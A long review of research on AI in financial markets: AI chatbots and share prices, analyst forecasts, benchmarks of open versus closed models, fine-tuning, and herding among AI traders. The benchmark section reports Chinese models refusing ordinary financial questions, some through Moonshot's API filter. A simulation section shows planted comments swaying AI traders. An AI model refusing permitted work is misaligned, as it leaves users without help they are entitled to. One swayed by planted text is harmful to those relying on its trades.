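On 31 August 2023, Chinese regulators allowed a first group of companies to offer chatbots to the public. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of One Price* (Da, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 companies that earned a relatively large share of their revenue abroad with 33 similar companies that earned little there. It tracked their share prices over the 60 trading days before the approvals and the 60 after.

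Across the periods before and after the approvals, A-shares in these companies cost an average of 2.19 times as much as H-shares. After the approvals, the ratio for companies with more foreign business fell by 0.105 relative to the others, or 4.8% of the average. A drop of that size would take a ratio of 2.19 to about 2.08, so most of the price gap would remain.

The fall was 8.8% for the companies with the most negative foreign press coverage and 6.3% for those that mainland retail investors had been buying most heavily. In the groups with the least negative coverage and the least retail buying, the changes were not statistically significant. That alone doesn't show that the effect differed between groups. A rough test divides the difference between two estimates by their combined standard error:

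z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²).

The published figures give a z-statistic of about 3.0 for retail buying, which is strong evidence of a difference, but only 1.4 for foreign coverage, where the difference could easily be due to chance.

Da and colleagues also found that, after the approvals, A-shares in the companies with more foreign business reacted more strongly than their H-shares to disappointing earnings announcements. Before the approvals, A-share prices had kept drifting for weeks after such news, but that extra drift was no longer detectable afterwards. When earnings fell, the share of negative sentences at earnings meetings rose by about 16 percentage points in investors' questions and about 10 points in managers' answers.

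The explanation for these changes is less certain. Da and colleagues asked Baidu's search engine and two chatbots, Baidu's ERNIE and Moonshot's Kimi, about the risks each of 147 companies faced abroad. About 30% of the sentences in the search results were negative, compared with 60% in ERNIE's answers and 74% in Kimi's. China blocks nearly half of the websites Kimi used.

But the price gap narrowed sharply soon after 31 August, and Kimi didn't launch until October. ERNIE, which was in the first group, used no blocked websites. Foreign sources therefore can't explain the initial narrowing, although ERNIE may have contributed to it by picking out bad news that mainland websites already carried. The main threat to the study is that another event that autumn could have lowered the A-share prices of companies with foreign business.

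### More sources, worse forecasts

In December 2023, the financial data company FactSet launched an AI tool called Mercury. Analysts could ask it questions in ordinary language and have it draw charts from FactSet's databases, and existing subscribers paid nothing extra. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) compared how reports that cited FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed. Its sample had 46,853 pairs, each made up of an analyst report and a company it covered, from January 2022 to October 2024.

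The FactSet reports came to use 26% more sources, cover 24% more topics and apply 21% more methods of analysis. They were also more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement. But their forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts covering the same companies.

Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who covered complicated sets of companies, had small teams or revised several forecasts on one day. Xue and colleagues think these analysts had more information than they could check and combine. To test this, they trained a statistical model to predict earnings from the same reports and financial data. The model's accuracy didn't fall, even where busy analysts did worse, so the information was probably still good.

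The main weakness is that Xue and colleagues could see whether a report cited FactSet but not whether anyone had used Mercury. FactSet's preview programme for AI products had just over 50 clients by the end of its 2024 financial year, so some of the reports may have involved no FactSet AI. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, and the analysts who started citing it may have differed from those who already did. The study adjusts for differences between analysts, brokers and companies, and finds no similar change in reports that cited three rival data providers. An industry-wide trend is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the study can't rule out a change in which analysts chose FactSet.

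The result qualifies the prediction that investors learn more when information is easier to get. Mercury made facts easier to collect, but analysts still had to spend time deciding what the facts meant. An analyst who asks for ten more sources on a retailer's leases may end up with a worse forecast if five other companies report that day.

### What companies choose to disclose

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 gave investors in many countries a new tool at once, which makes its effect hard to isolate. CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?* describes a comparison of American shares in the year before the launch and the year after. Shares of companies with a lot of public information traded more and were priced more efficiently after the launch, while little changed for other companies. This fits the idea that AI mainly makes public records easier to use, but markets also differed in many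 other ways between those two years.

Companies may also respond by publishing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* studies managers' voluntary forecasts of their companies' results. Its theoretical model depends on two kinds of mistake: a human reader may overlook a forecast, and an AI system, though it finds every real forecast, sometimes invents one for a company that published none.

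Suppose 80 companies with good prospects publish forecasts and their shares are worth $100 each. Another 20, worth $60 each, say nothing. If AI invents a good forecast for five of the silent companies, investors see 85 good forecasts and can't tell which are real. On average, those companies are worth

(80 × $100 + 5 × $60) / 85 = $97.65.

Honest companies lose a little because investors trust forecasts less, and five silent companies get a much higher price than they should. Both effects make silence more attractive, especially to a company whose news is only slightly better than average.

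To test the prediction, the study compares companies covered by analysts with technical training, who are more likely to use AI, with companies that have no such analysts, from early 2021 to the end of 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of forecasts issued by the first group fell relative to the second by 19.8% of the sample average. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, and the gap began to appear one quarter after it.

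The comparison depends on managers noticing how their analysts work. Analysts with technical training may also cover companies whose business AI disrupted, and those companies' managers might have published fewer forecasts because the future had become harder to predict. The study acknowledges that it can't fully rule this out. The decline was larger at companies with foreign operations, which the study expects to be harder for AI to read correctly.

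Prices absorbed the remaining forecasts faster, but the study found no significant increase in the total information in prices. Reduced disclosure may have offset the benefit of faster reading, or a year of data after the launch may be too little to detect a small gain. If companies do disclose less, private research becomes more valuable again, and the analyst who was about to give up visiting the retailer's supplier would have a better reason to go.

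This evidence comes from an early version of ChatGPT. In 10,000 test queries about companies' forecasts, it often invented forecasts or missed real ones. The incentive to stay silent should weaken if newer models invent fewer forecasts, whether their weights are open or closed.

### Would a downloaded model have made a difference?

A fund with its own copy of a model could have kept using it during an OpenAI outage or a ban on ChatGPT. The table shows how the effect depends on where the model runs.

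| How the fund uses the model | The developer's servers fail | A government blocks the developer's service |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through the developer's API | Access stops unless another company also sells the model | Same, if the block doesn't cover the other seller |
| Open model through the developer's API | The fund can move to another host | The fund can move to a host that the block doesn't cover |
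| Open model on the fund's own machines | No effect | No effect on the copy it has |

Developers of open models have outages too. Wu's registry records 35 consecutive hourly reports from Moonshot during one failure of its Kimi service in July 2026. Customers could have moved to another host if they had an account there and it had spare capacity.

Outages have become more common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports 51 days of major disruption across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, compared with six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

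Even so, avoiding outages would probably change total trading very little. Wu's registry lists 887 hours of disruption to OpenAI's services for developers between January 2025 and October 2026, or about 5.5% of the time. If trading fell by 6% in each of those hours, total volume would be about 0.3% lower. This estimate could be too high because many disruptions are partial, or too low because investors rely on AI more than they did in 2023. A single fund could still lose a lot if its model failed an hour after a company whose shares it held reported bad results.

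These studies don't test the other possible advantages of open weights. An outage doesn't show whether investors would ask different questions if they could ask them privately, or make better forecasts with a model they had fine-tuned. Mercury also depended on FactSet's databases, so a broker that replaced it with a free model would still have to pay for the data and connect it to the model.

The Chinese study suggests that open weights alone may do little for small investors. Meta had released Llama 2 for general download six weeks before the approvals, but the model handled Chinese poorly and required setup. If Da and colleagues are right about the cause, prices changed when ordinary investors got a chatbot that worked in their language and needed no setup.

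## Can investors do their research as well with open models, and who gains?

Open models do investment research nearly as well as closed ones on most tests so far. When both get the same documents or tools, the best open model usually scores three to five points lower. Scores depend much more on how well the software around a model finds the right data than on whether the model is open or closed. Training a model on an investor's own judgements can also help a lot, but it takes expertise that few small investors have. Free weights therefore probably do more for firms that can customise them than for individuals.

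### How close are the scores?

Four tests from 2026 compare open and closed models on financial work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tests models on questions about passages from annual reports. *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tests them on working through analysts' calculations, and *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tests them on open-ended research questions. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) uses Japanese professional exams in accounting, tax and banking.

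| Test | Best closed model | Best open model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual reports (Spörer) | Claude Opus 4.6, 88.4% | Kimi K2.6, 83.5% | 4.9 |
| Analysts' calculations (Wang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 58.8% | GLM 5.1, 54.9% | 3.9 |
| Research questions, same tools (Zhang and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5, 49.2% | Kimi K3, 46.4% | 2.8 |
| Japanese exams from memory (Sugiura and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5, 95.8% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 83.4% | 12.4 |
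| The same exams with web access | GPT-6 Astra, 97.3% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 92.9% | 4.4 |

For each of 495 annual reports, Spörer asked six questions, such as what the company's revenue was and which business segments it had. Software cut each report into passages of 1,000 tokens and gave every model the five that best matched the question. A Claude model compared the answers with ones that people had written. Kimi K2.6 came third of twenty models, and only 0.13% of its claims had no support in the report.

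Kimi K2.6 also scored slightly higher than the human annotators, who got 82.8%. But the models' scores leave out 575 of the 2,967 questions, or 19.4%, because the software hadn't found the passages needed to answer them. The annotators had to find the passages themselves. On the omitted questions, Kimi K2.6 and three other models were right 20% to 29% of the time. Taking 25% for Kimi K2.6, its accuracy on all the questions would be

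0.806 × 83.5% + 0.194 × 25% ≈ 72%.

The same calculation gives about 74% for Claude Opus 4.6, so both models score well below the annotators. The gap between the two models shrinks to about two points, but different versions of Claude graded them, so a difference this small is unreliable.

The models from Chinese companies refused ordinary financial questions 18 times in 23,736 attempts. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. GLM 5 refused questions about Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions protests in Hong Kong. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 more questions, including six about Nintendo, when Spörer used Moonshot's own API, but answered all of them when the same requests went through another company.

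Moonshot's filter therefore seems to be part of its service rather than the model's weights. A fund running its own copy of Kimi K2.6 would probably have got all 20 answers. The test wasn't designed to detect slanted answers about Chinese companies, which would be harder to notice than refusals.

### From reading to research

Finding the right documents and deciding what to calculate are harder than reading a supplied passage. For BigFinanceBench, 52 finance professionals wrote 928 tasks. One task is to calculate how much lower adjusted operating profit at Dayforce, a software company, would be if spending on software development counted as a cost. The models could search the web and company filings and run calculations, and two AI judges gave them points for each correct step.

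GLM 5.1 was 3.9 points behind the best closed models on this measure, but it reached the right final answer only 35.7% of the time, compared with 44.3% for GPT-5.5. An investor who acts on the answer would care more about this 8.6-point gap. Kimi K2.6, which did well on annual reports, earned only 45.2% of the points. In a third of its attempts, it used all 50 allowed steps without submitting an answer.

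Wang and colleagues' choice of tasks probably favors the open models. They kept a task only if the research agent built by their company, Rogo, and at least one of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini had failed it. This removed many tasks that closed models could do, without a similar check for open ones. The gap between open and closed models could be larger on an analyst's everyday work.

FrontierFinance tests longer answers. Finance experts wrote 220 research questions and an average of 52 yes-or-no criteria for each, and a majority of three AI judges decided which criteria an answer met. Kimi K3 took about twice as long as Claude Fable 5 but cost $0.90 per question instead of $4.06. A fund that asked 300 such questions a month would pay $270 instead of $1,218. Price therefore matters more for these questions than for reading annual reports, where a small fund would save less than $100 a month.

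Better tools made more difference than a better model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.0% with web search alone and 45.0% with finance tools that included company filings, market prices and a calculator. GPT-5.5 more than doubled its score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve. The highest score, 56.0%, went to a system from Samaya AI, which created the test. Samaya sells financial AI, so its result needs independent confirmation, but Opus and GPT-5.5 also improved with public tools.

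The Japanese exams show where open models are still weak. Sugiura and colleagues used exams held between May and August 2026 so that the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. Without tools, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 48.1% on the tax accountants' exam, while the closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 79.4%. Most mistakes came from not knowing a rule, and calculation errors were rare.

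When the models could look up the law online, the overall gap fell from 12.4 points to 4.4. Kimi K3.1 Pro still lost 7.1 points out of 100, more than two and a half times as many as GPT-6 Astra. Open models weren't always cheaper. Without tools, Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash beat every open model and cost 2.5 cents per question, while Kimi K3.1 Pro cost 14.5 cents.

### Predicting returns from headlines

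A correct answer about a company's revenue doesn't necessarily help anyone earn a profit. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and Deepseek*, tested something closer to that goal. They had GPT-3.5 label front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal as good, bad or neutral news for the stock market, then calculated the share of good news in each month from 1996 to 2022. They used it to predict the market's return in the following month:

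rₜ₊₁ = α + βGₜ + εₜ₊₁,

where Gₜ is the share of good news in month t and rₜ₊₁ is the next month's return above the risk-free rate.

GPT-3.5's labels explained only 1.37% of the variation in returns, but monthly returns are so hard to predict that even a weak signal can be worth money. By the paper's calculation, an investor who used the forecasts to move between shares and safe assets would have earned a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, of 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the market.

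DeepSeek-R1 received the same prompts and headlines, but its labels didn't predict returns. They matched what the market did in the same month and closely followed a measure of investors' mood. Chen and colleagues attribute this to R1's training, which emphasized Chinese more, while ChatGPT's was better suited to English. They may be right, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show it.

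GPT-3.5 may also have had an unfair advantage over a real investor. Its training text ran until September 2021, so when it labelled a headline from 2008, it could have drawn on text about what happened next. Chen and colleagues reply that its labels predicted returns about as well after that date, though this leaves only 15 months of data. Hindsight is also unlikely to explain its lead over R1, a newer model probably trained on at least as much text about the earlier years.

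The result is weak evidence about open weights in general. R1 was much better than GPT-3.5 at reasoning, so strong benchmark scores don't guarantee useful trading signals. Both models are now out of date, and any pattern that GPT-3.5 found may have disappeared as investors traded on it.

### Training a model on investors' judgement

The best evidence for a specific advantage of open weights comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes how the two firms fine-tuned Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B to sort through what Bridgewater's investors read.

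They tested six tasks, such as deciding whether a news article would interest a senior investor and finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. With simple instructions, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50%. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised this to the mid-70s, and the best closed model reached 78.2%.

To train Qwen, the team bought labels from people who weren't finance experts, and many were wrong. They trained a model on these labels and looked for documents where its answers differed from the labels. Bridgewater's investors then checked only those documents. Next, the team trained Qwen by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and gets a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy on documents held back for testing rose from 44.8% to 84.7%. It made 30% fewer mistakes than the best closed model and cost 13.8 times less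 to run.

Thinking Machines and Bridgewater designed and ran this test themselves, and both had an interest in the result. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines earns its revenue from Tinker, the fine-tuning tool used in the project, and that Bridgewater is a customer. The Decoder also notes that the comparison wasn't independent (*GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*).

Qwen also had an advantage in the comparison because it was trained on the investors' labels, while the closed models received written instructions. Some developers of closed models offer fine-tuning too, and a fine-tuned closed model might have done as well. The results therefore show that training on expert judgement works, but not that it requires open weights. Open weights did let Bridgewater choose its own training method and keep the finished model.

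The project also shows that customising a model takes a lot of skill. The team made three main changes to the standard training method, and leaving out any one of them reduced accuracy to between 72% and 75%. A fund that downloaded Qwen and trained it with less skill could have ended up with a worse tool than the closed model it was already paying to use.

Bridgewater uses its model only to select what people should read. That could free up time for visits to suppliers and other original research, but the companies didn't measure whether Bridgewater's investors learned more or earned higher returns.

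### The same model with different documents

Two investors can use the same model and get very different results because one has better software for finding facts. Du and Tang (2025) measured this in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* by asking six models the same 432 questions about figures in American companies' annual reports. The models included open ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba and closed ones from Google. Du and Tang supplied the information in twelve different ways and counted an answer as correct only if the model also cited the evidence for it.

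| What the models received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passages found by keyword search | 47.2% |
| Passages from software that keeps tables intact | 58.8% |
| Machine-readable figures selected by a search | 82.4% |
| All the machine-readable figures in the report | 94.2% |
| Only the facts needed, as plain text | 99.5% |

The range from 47.2% to 99.5% is far wider than any gap between the best open and closed models on the 2026 tests. With keyword search, the typical difference between the six models was about six points. Accuracy also depended on search in Spörer's results. Across all twenty models, it was 77.9% when the software found enough of the right text and 12.0% when it didn't.

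The 99.5% result is artificial because anyone who can already pick out the exact facts hardly needs a model to read them. The 94.2% result is more useful to a small investor. American companies have to publish many of their figures in a machine-readable format, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission provides these for free, so an investor who knows about this data and can connect it to a model could get most of the benefit without paying for it.

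But the questions covered only standard items, such as total assets and profit margins, and didn't test the judgement an analyst needs to decide, for example, whether a retailer's leases will hurt its profits. To help with such judgements, a large fund may also have paid databases, records of past research and specialists who notice when an answer looks wrong. Du and Tang tested models, not investors, so their results don't show how much these advantages are worth in trading.

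### Who uses AI to invest?

Many individual investors already use AI, but those who know more about finance seem to get more from it. In *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 American retail investors and found that 47.2% had used generative AI for investing, though 41% of those users did so only rarely. Investors with more financial education were more likely to use it, and used it for harder work such as doing calculations, comparing companies and reading earnings call transcripts.

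The true share of users at the time was probably lower. About half the respondents came from an online survey site and the rest from Public, a brokerage app with its own AI chatbot, so they may have been unusually comfortable with technology. The survey is two years old, though, and many more people use AI now. The more important result is the difference between more and less knowledgeable investors, which Blankespoor and colleagues warn could widen the gap between them.

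Half the respondents listed data privacy as a limitation of AI. Running an open model at home would keep their questions private, but people who struggle to see how a chatbot could help them are unlikely to install one.

*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.7 million questions about shares that users sent to a large Chinese AI platform in the first half of 2024. The questions varied with users' financial sophistication. Over time, they also became more specific and used more of the financial terms from earlier answers, so some users may have been learning from the AI. That would narrow the gap in skill between investors a little, although the people who kept using the platform may simply have been the keenest to learn.

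Ecker and colleagues found more signs of informed trading in shares that attracted more AI use. These shares were also harder to trade without moving the price. This fits the idea that AI helps some investors find things out, at a cost to those who trade with them. But the study found only an association, and interesting news could attract both AI users and well-informed traders.

### Will open weights narrow the gap?

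Open models may narrow the gap between small investors and large funds, because a small investor can now get a model almost as good as the one a large fund uses. On FrontierFinance, Kimi K3 nearly matched Claude Fable 5 for less than a quarter of the price. A broker or software company can also add good data and search to an open model and spread the cost over thousands of customers, so small investors don't have to build everything themselves.

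Customisation could widen the gap between large and small funds because it costs both about the same, while the benefit grows with the amount invested. If a customised model costs F a year and raises returns by a fraction g, a fund needs assets of more than F / g to profit from it. Suppose experts' labels, engineers and computing cost $500,000 a year and raise returns by 0.1 percentage points. A fund would then need $500 million to break even. A $5 billion fund would gain $5 million a year before costs, while a $50 million fund would gain only $50,000.

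This somewhat overstates the advantage of size, because a very large fund moves prices against itself when it trades and may not earn the full 0.1 points on all its money. Customisation may also get cheaper as tools like Tinker improve. But expert judgement will probably stay scarce, and firms have little reason to share it. Bridgewater and Thinking Machines published their training method but describe the finished model as proprietary.

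The second prediction looks more likely for now. Individuals could already use free or cheap closed chatbots, so open weights add less to their basic access than to what a skilled firm can do with a model. Medium-sized funds may gain the most. They have enough money and expertise to adapt an open model but, unlike the largest firms, might not have been able to build their own model or negotiate special terms with a closed developer.

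## Do investors who rely on the same models trade alike?

Investors who rely on the same models probably do trade alike to some extent, but there is little evidence from real markets. American shares moved together less when ChatGPT was down, which suggests that investors who use it react to some things in the same way. In simulated markets, traders that run on the same model often all buy or all sell, and capable models behave alike even when different companies made them. This makes prices more accurate when the models are right and less accurate when they are wrong. Open weights could make investors' mistakes more varied, but apparently no one has tested this directly.

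### Why shared mistakes don't average out

Suppose a retailer's share is worth $100 and each investor's estimate is typically off by $10. If the errors are independent, the high and low estimates mostly cancel out, and the average of 100 estimates is typically off by only $1. Correlated errors, which many investors share, don't cancel out. If everyone's model leaves out the same lease costs, the average of a million estimates will still be too high.

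Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for the variance of the average of N estimates:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N,

where σ² is the variance of one investor's error and ρ is the average correlation between two investors' errors. The second term shrinks as more investors join, but the first doesn't.

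| Number of investors | Typical error of the average, independent errors | Typical error, correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $5.70 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $5.07 |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $5.00 |

If investors' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average estimate of even a huge crowd is no more accurate than that of four independent investors. A market price differs from a simple average because some investors trade more than others and a well-informed fund can bet against the crowd. But that bet is risky, because the crowd's error may last longer than the fund can hold its position.

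### Evidence from ChatGPT outages

Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) looks for herding among American retail investors. It covers 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, which lasted 101 minutes on average, and 2,340 stocks that retail investors trade actively. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Retail trading fell by about 6% during the outages, much as in the other outage studies.

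Share prices also moved together less during ChatGPT outages. The strongest common movement normally explained 17.0% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market, but only 11.4% during outages. Within industries, it fell from 20.8% to 14.1%. This is what we'd expect if ChatGPT usually gives investors similar ideas about many companies at once.

But prices also move together on news about the whole economy, and with only 21 outages, a few afternoons without such news could account for much of the difference. As a check, the study leaves out outages that coincided with inflation figures or Federal Reserve minutes, but this doesn't remove every source of news. Another reason for caution is that market-wide volatility was 27.5% lower during outages, which is a lot to attribute to a 6% fall in retail trading.

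Retail investors' orders are more direct evidence of herding than prices are, but the results are mixed. Orders did not become significantly less one-sided during ChatGPT outages, though they should have if ChatGPT had been pushing people to one side of the market. The balance between buying and selling swung back and forth more, as it might if people were reacting less alike. Orders for different shares in the same industry were also less alike during outages, but the drop in similarity across the whole market wasn't statistically significant.

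He also tested whether these shared reactions were justified. Outside outages, shares that retail investors were selling heavily fell a little further over the next 15 minutes, then recovered within three to five days, which suggests the sellers had overreacted. Shares sold heavily during outages showed no such recovery, but the difference is only weakly significant after three days and not significant after five.

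The study also reports that price impact fell by 15% during outages. Cheng and colleagues had seen a similar fall and took it as a sign that informed investors had stopped trading. The study instead explains the fall by saying that retail investors without ChatGPT traded more often against recent price movements, which makes it easier for others to find someone to trade with. The first explanation implies that ChatGPT brings information into prices, and the second implies that it mostly adds shared noise. Both could be partly right, and price impact alone can't show which matters more.

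The data don't include individual trading accounts or the questions people asked ChatGPT. They also can't show whether people would trade less alike if they used a variety of models, because all the outages affected a single closed service.

### When capable models agree

Simulations let researchers choose which model each trader uses. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 market situations and recorded how much each model would buy or sell. They removed the part of each response explained by the gap between the share's price and its value, then compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models.

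Pairs of more capable models were more alike in their leftover behaviour, and whether the same company had built both made no significant difference. By the paper's estimate, averaging any number of these models would remove only about half of the leftover variance, about as much as averaging two independent models would.

The leftover behaviour includes reasonable responses to things such as a recent price trend, so not all of it is error. Seven models are also a small sample, and the 21 comparisons aren't independent because each model appears in six of them. Weaker models may look less alike only because their answers are more random. But Ross and colleagues cite similar results from outside finance. In a comparison of more than 350 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and another study found that such agreement increases with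 the models' ability.

Agreement among traders can help keep prices accurate. In a simulated market for one share, the share's true value changed from $100 to $120 and later to $90. The AI traders in each market all ran on the same model, and the other traders bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced random ones. With only AI traders, it was off by an average of $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

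The AI traders did well because they all received a roughly correct estimate of the share's value. In another version of the test, they also read eight comments in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AIs, the price error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

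This was an extreme test, because the comments were unanimous and told the traders to use the lower figure. It is also better evidence about shared information than about shared models, since traders running on different models might have believed the same comments. Because the estimate of value was free, the simulation can't show whether anyone would pay to find it, or whether traders would give their own clues less weight, as Shimao's theory predicts.

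### One announcement, two wordings

Most orders in a market can come from one model even when the traders use several. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with 15 traders, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families of open-weight models. In one experiment, a company announced that it would cut a fifth of its staff. One version gave only the facts, while the other also explained the consequences and described how traders were reacting.

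The table shows the orders that followed, added up over 30 simulated markets for each version.

| Model family | Factual announcement | Explanatory announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 21 buys, no sells | 112 buys, no sells |
| Qwen | 5 buys, 67 sells | 9 buys, 51 sells |
| Llama | 7 buys, 20 sells | 4 buys, 19 sells |
| Mistral's share of all orders | 17.5% | 57.4% |

The wording mainly changed how often the Mistral traders acted, from 14% of their opportunities to 75%, and hardly changed whether each model family tended to buy or sell. As a result, the market went from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells, even though the mix of models stayed the same.

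When all 15 traders used the same model, they took the same side. After an announcement that a company would issue new shares, all-Mistral markets produced only buy orders and all-Qwen markets produced only sell orders. In markets that mixed models, all the orders were on one side in only four of 30 cases.

Li and Bandyopadhyay then ran a larger test with six new announcements, fixing their analysis in advance. Adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts moved an average of 21% of trading decisions from some model families to others. A repeat with different wording moved 14%. But the same families gained in both versions for only three of the six announcements, so it is hard to predict which models a text will prompt to trade. The comments also made the text longer, and the test can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of the added length.

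The paper also shows by calculation how investors could make a price less accurate by all choosing a better model. Suppose AI users have three-quarters of the influence on the price and other investors have the rest. Both groups' individual errors have a variance of 1, and the AI users are split equally among three models whose errors are independent. The variance of the price error is then

(1/4)² × 1 + (3/4)² × (1/3) = 0.25.

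If all the AI users switch to one model with an error variance of 0.5, the result is

(1/4)² × 1 + (3/4)² × 0.5 ≈ 0.34.

Each AI user now has a model with half the error variance of the old ones, but the price is less accurate. The price would be at least as accurate as before only if the single model's error variance were at most a third of each old model's.

### From simulations to real prices

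None of these simulations can show how much shared models distort real prices. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with only one share, whose true value they set, and no well-informed human investors to trade against the AI's mistakes. Li and Bandyopadhyay's shares had no true value, so their experiments can't show whether prices became more accurate. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion weights each, and may behave quite differently from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

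Real funds also have different data, goals and risk limits, and usually a person who can reject a model's advice. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in June 2026. The report found little evidence that anyone used generative AI for fully autonomous trading, though financial firms were exploring AI agents that could carry out several steps of a trade.

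Human investors herd even without AI. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite a repeat of a classic herding experiment in which AI traders relied more on their private information, and followed others less, than human professionals had.

International evidence suggests that similar strategies are most harmful in a crisis. In *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy*, Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas (2026) studied money flowing into and out of shares in 19 emerging markets between 2000 and 2024. They found that herding by algorithmic funds increased outflows after US interest-rate shocks, but only when markets were volatile. The result is weaker without the 2008–09 crisis and depends on how they define a volatile period. Most of the data predate today's chatbots, so they concern trading algorithms in general.

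### What would open weights change?

Open weights give investors more models to choose from and let them customise them. Ross and colleagues divide the sources of traders' behaviour into the model, the information everyone receives, and factors particular to each trader. The table assumes that these account for 40, 20 and 40 of an error variance of 100, and that customising a model makes half of its error different for each fund. It shows the variance that would remain after averaging a very large number of investors.

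| What investors use | Variance that remains | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One model, unchanged | 60 | $7.75 |
| One model, customised by each fund | 40 | $6.32 |
| Four equally popular models, unchanged | 30 | $5.48 |
| Four equally popular models, customised by each fund | 25 | $5.00 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, variety and customisation both help, but neither removes errors from news that everyone reads. A fund that trains a model on notes from its own supplier visits could reduce that problem a little, because it would also have information that others lack. If funds all buy the same training data, customising their models could make them more alike.

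Customising a model takes skill, so many firms will probably use popular open models almost unchanged. Kimi accounts for an estimated 61% of American companies' spending on open models. If investors relied on it for the same share of their trades, the errors of all the models they used would cancel out no better than if they had split their trades equally among three independent models. The many variants of Qwen may also share many of the original's mistakes.

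It is also doubtful that open and closed models make errors independently. If Moonshot and DeepSeek trained their models on American models' answers, as US agencies allege, some of the American models' errors may have carried over. Ross and colleagues' results can't resolve the question of independence, because the two open models among the eight they list, both from Meta, have the lowest chatbot ratings. An effect of openness would therefore be hard to separate from an effect of ability.

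Open weights may do more to spread out changes in investors' views over time. When OpenAI updates a closed model, many customers switch to the new version at once and could all change their view of a company in the same week. Funds with their own copies of a model can update when they choose.

Open weights could also help supervisors, who could give a model the same announcement in a thousand wordings and count how often it would sell. Li and Bandyopadhyay called the models 1.62 million times in their main test, which took two weeks on a university's computers, although a very large model would cost far more to test. Supervisors can also test a closed model through an API, but the developer may later change the model.

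Even with the weights, the supervisor would need each fund's fine-tuned version, instructions and data to test what the fund uses. Li and Bandyopadhyay's results suggest that it would also need to know which models' answers lead to trades, not just which models funds have installed.

### What regulators say about relying on a few providers

He cites warnings about herding and the concentration of AI tools from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2023), the IMF (2024) and the Bank of England (2025). The FSB's June report again lists dependence on a few outside providers and correlated markets among the four main ways AI could threaten financial stability. The others are cyberattacks and problems with models, data and governance.

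The report proposes 12 voluntary practices for financial firms. The last covers outside AI suppliers, including concentration and how to keep operating if one fails. The FSB published the final version in October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August about the most advanced AI models. According to FSB (2026), he stressed cyber risk and called for safe model release and more resilient outside providers. He also warned that optimism about AI, together with heavy borrowing and high share prices, could make a market fall worse. Investors can share that optimism even if they use different models or none.

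In October 2025, the FSB announced a report on financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers, including how easily firms could replace one (FSB 2025). A-Team Insight, a trade publication, says in its account of the report that open-weight models and smaller providers may reduce some of this reliance. It also relays the FSB's caution that reasoning models could cost more to run even if they are cheaper to train.

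The FSB divides the supply of generative AI into hardware, cloud computing, training data, trained models and applications. Open weights mainly add choice among trained models. A bank that downloads Kimi may still depend on Nvidia for chips and on Amazon or Microsoft for cloud computing.

Open weights also do more to reduce dependence on one provider than to prevent correlated errors. If ten companies host Kimi, a fund will get much the same answers from all ten. A supervisor who counted only providers would conclude that the market was diverse, even if every fund had overlooked the same lease costs.

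## How do markets react when a model's weights are released?

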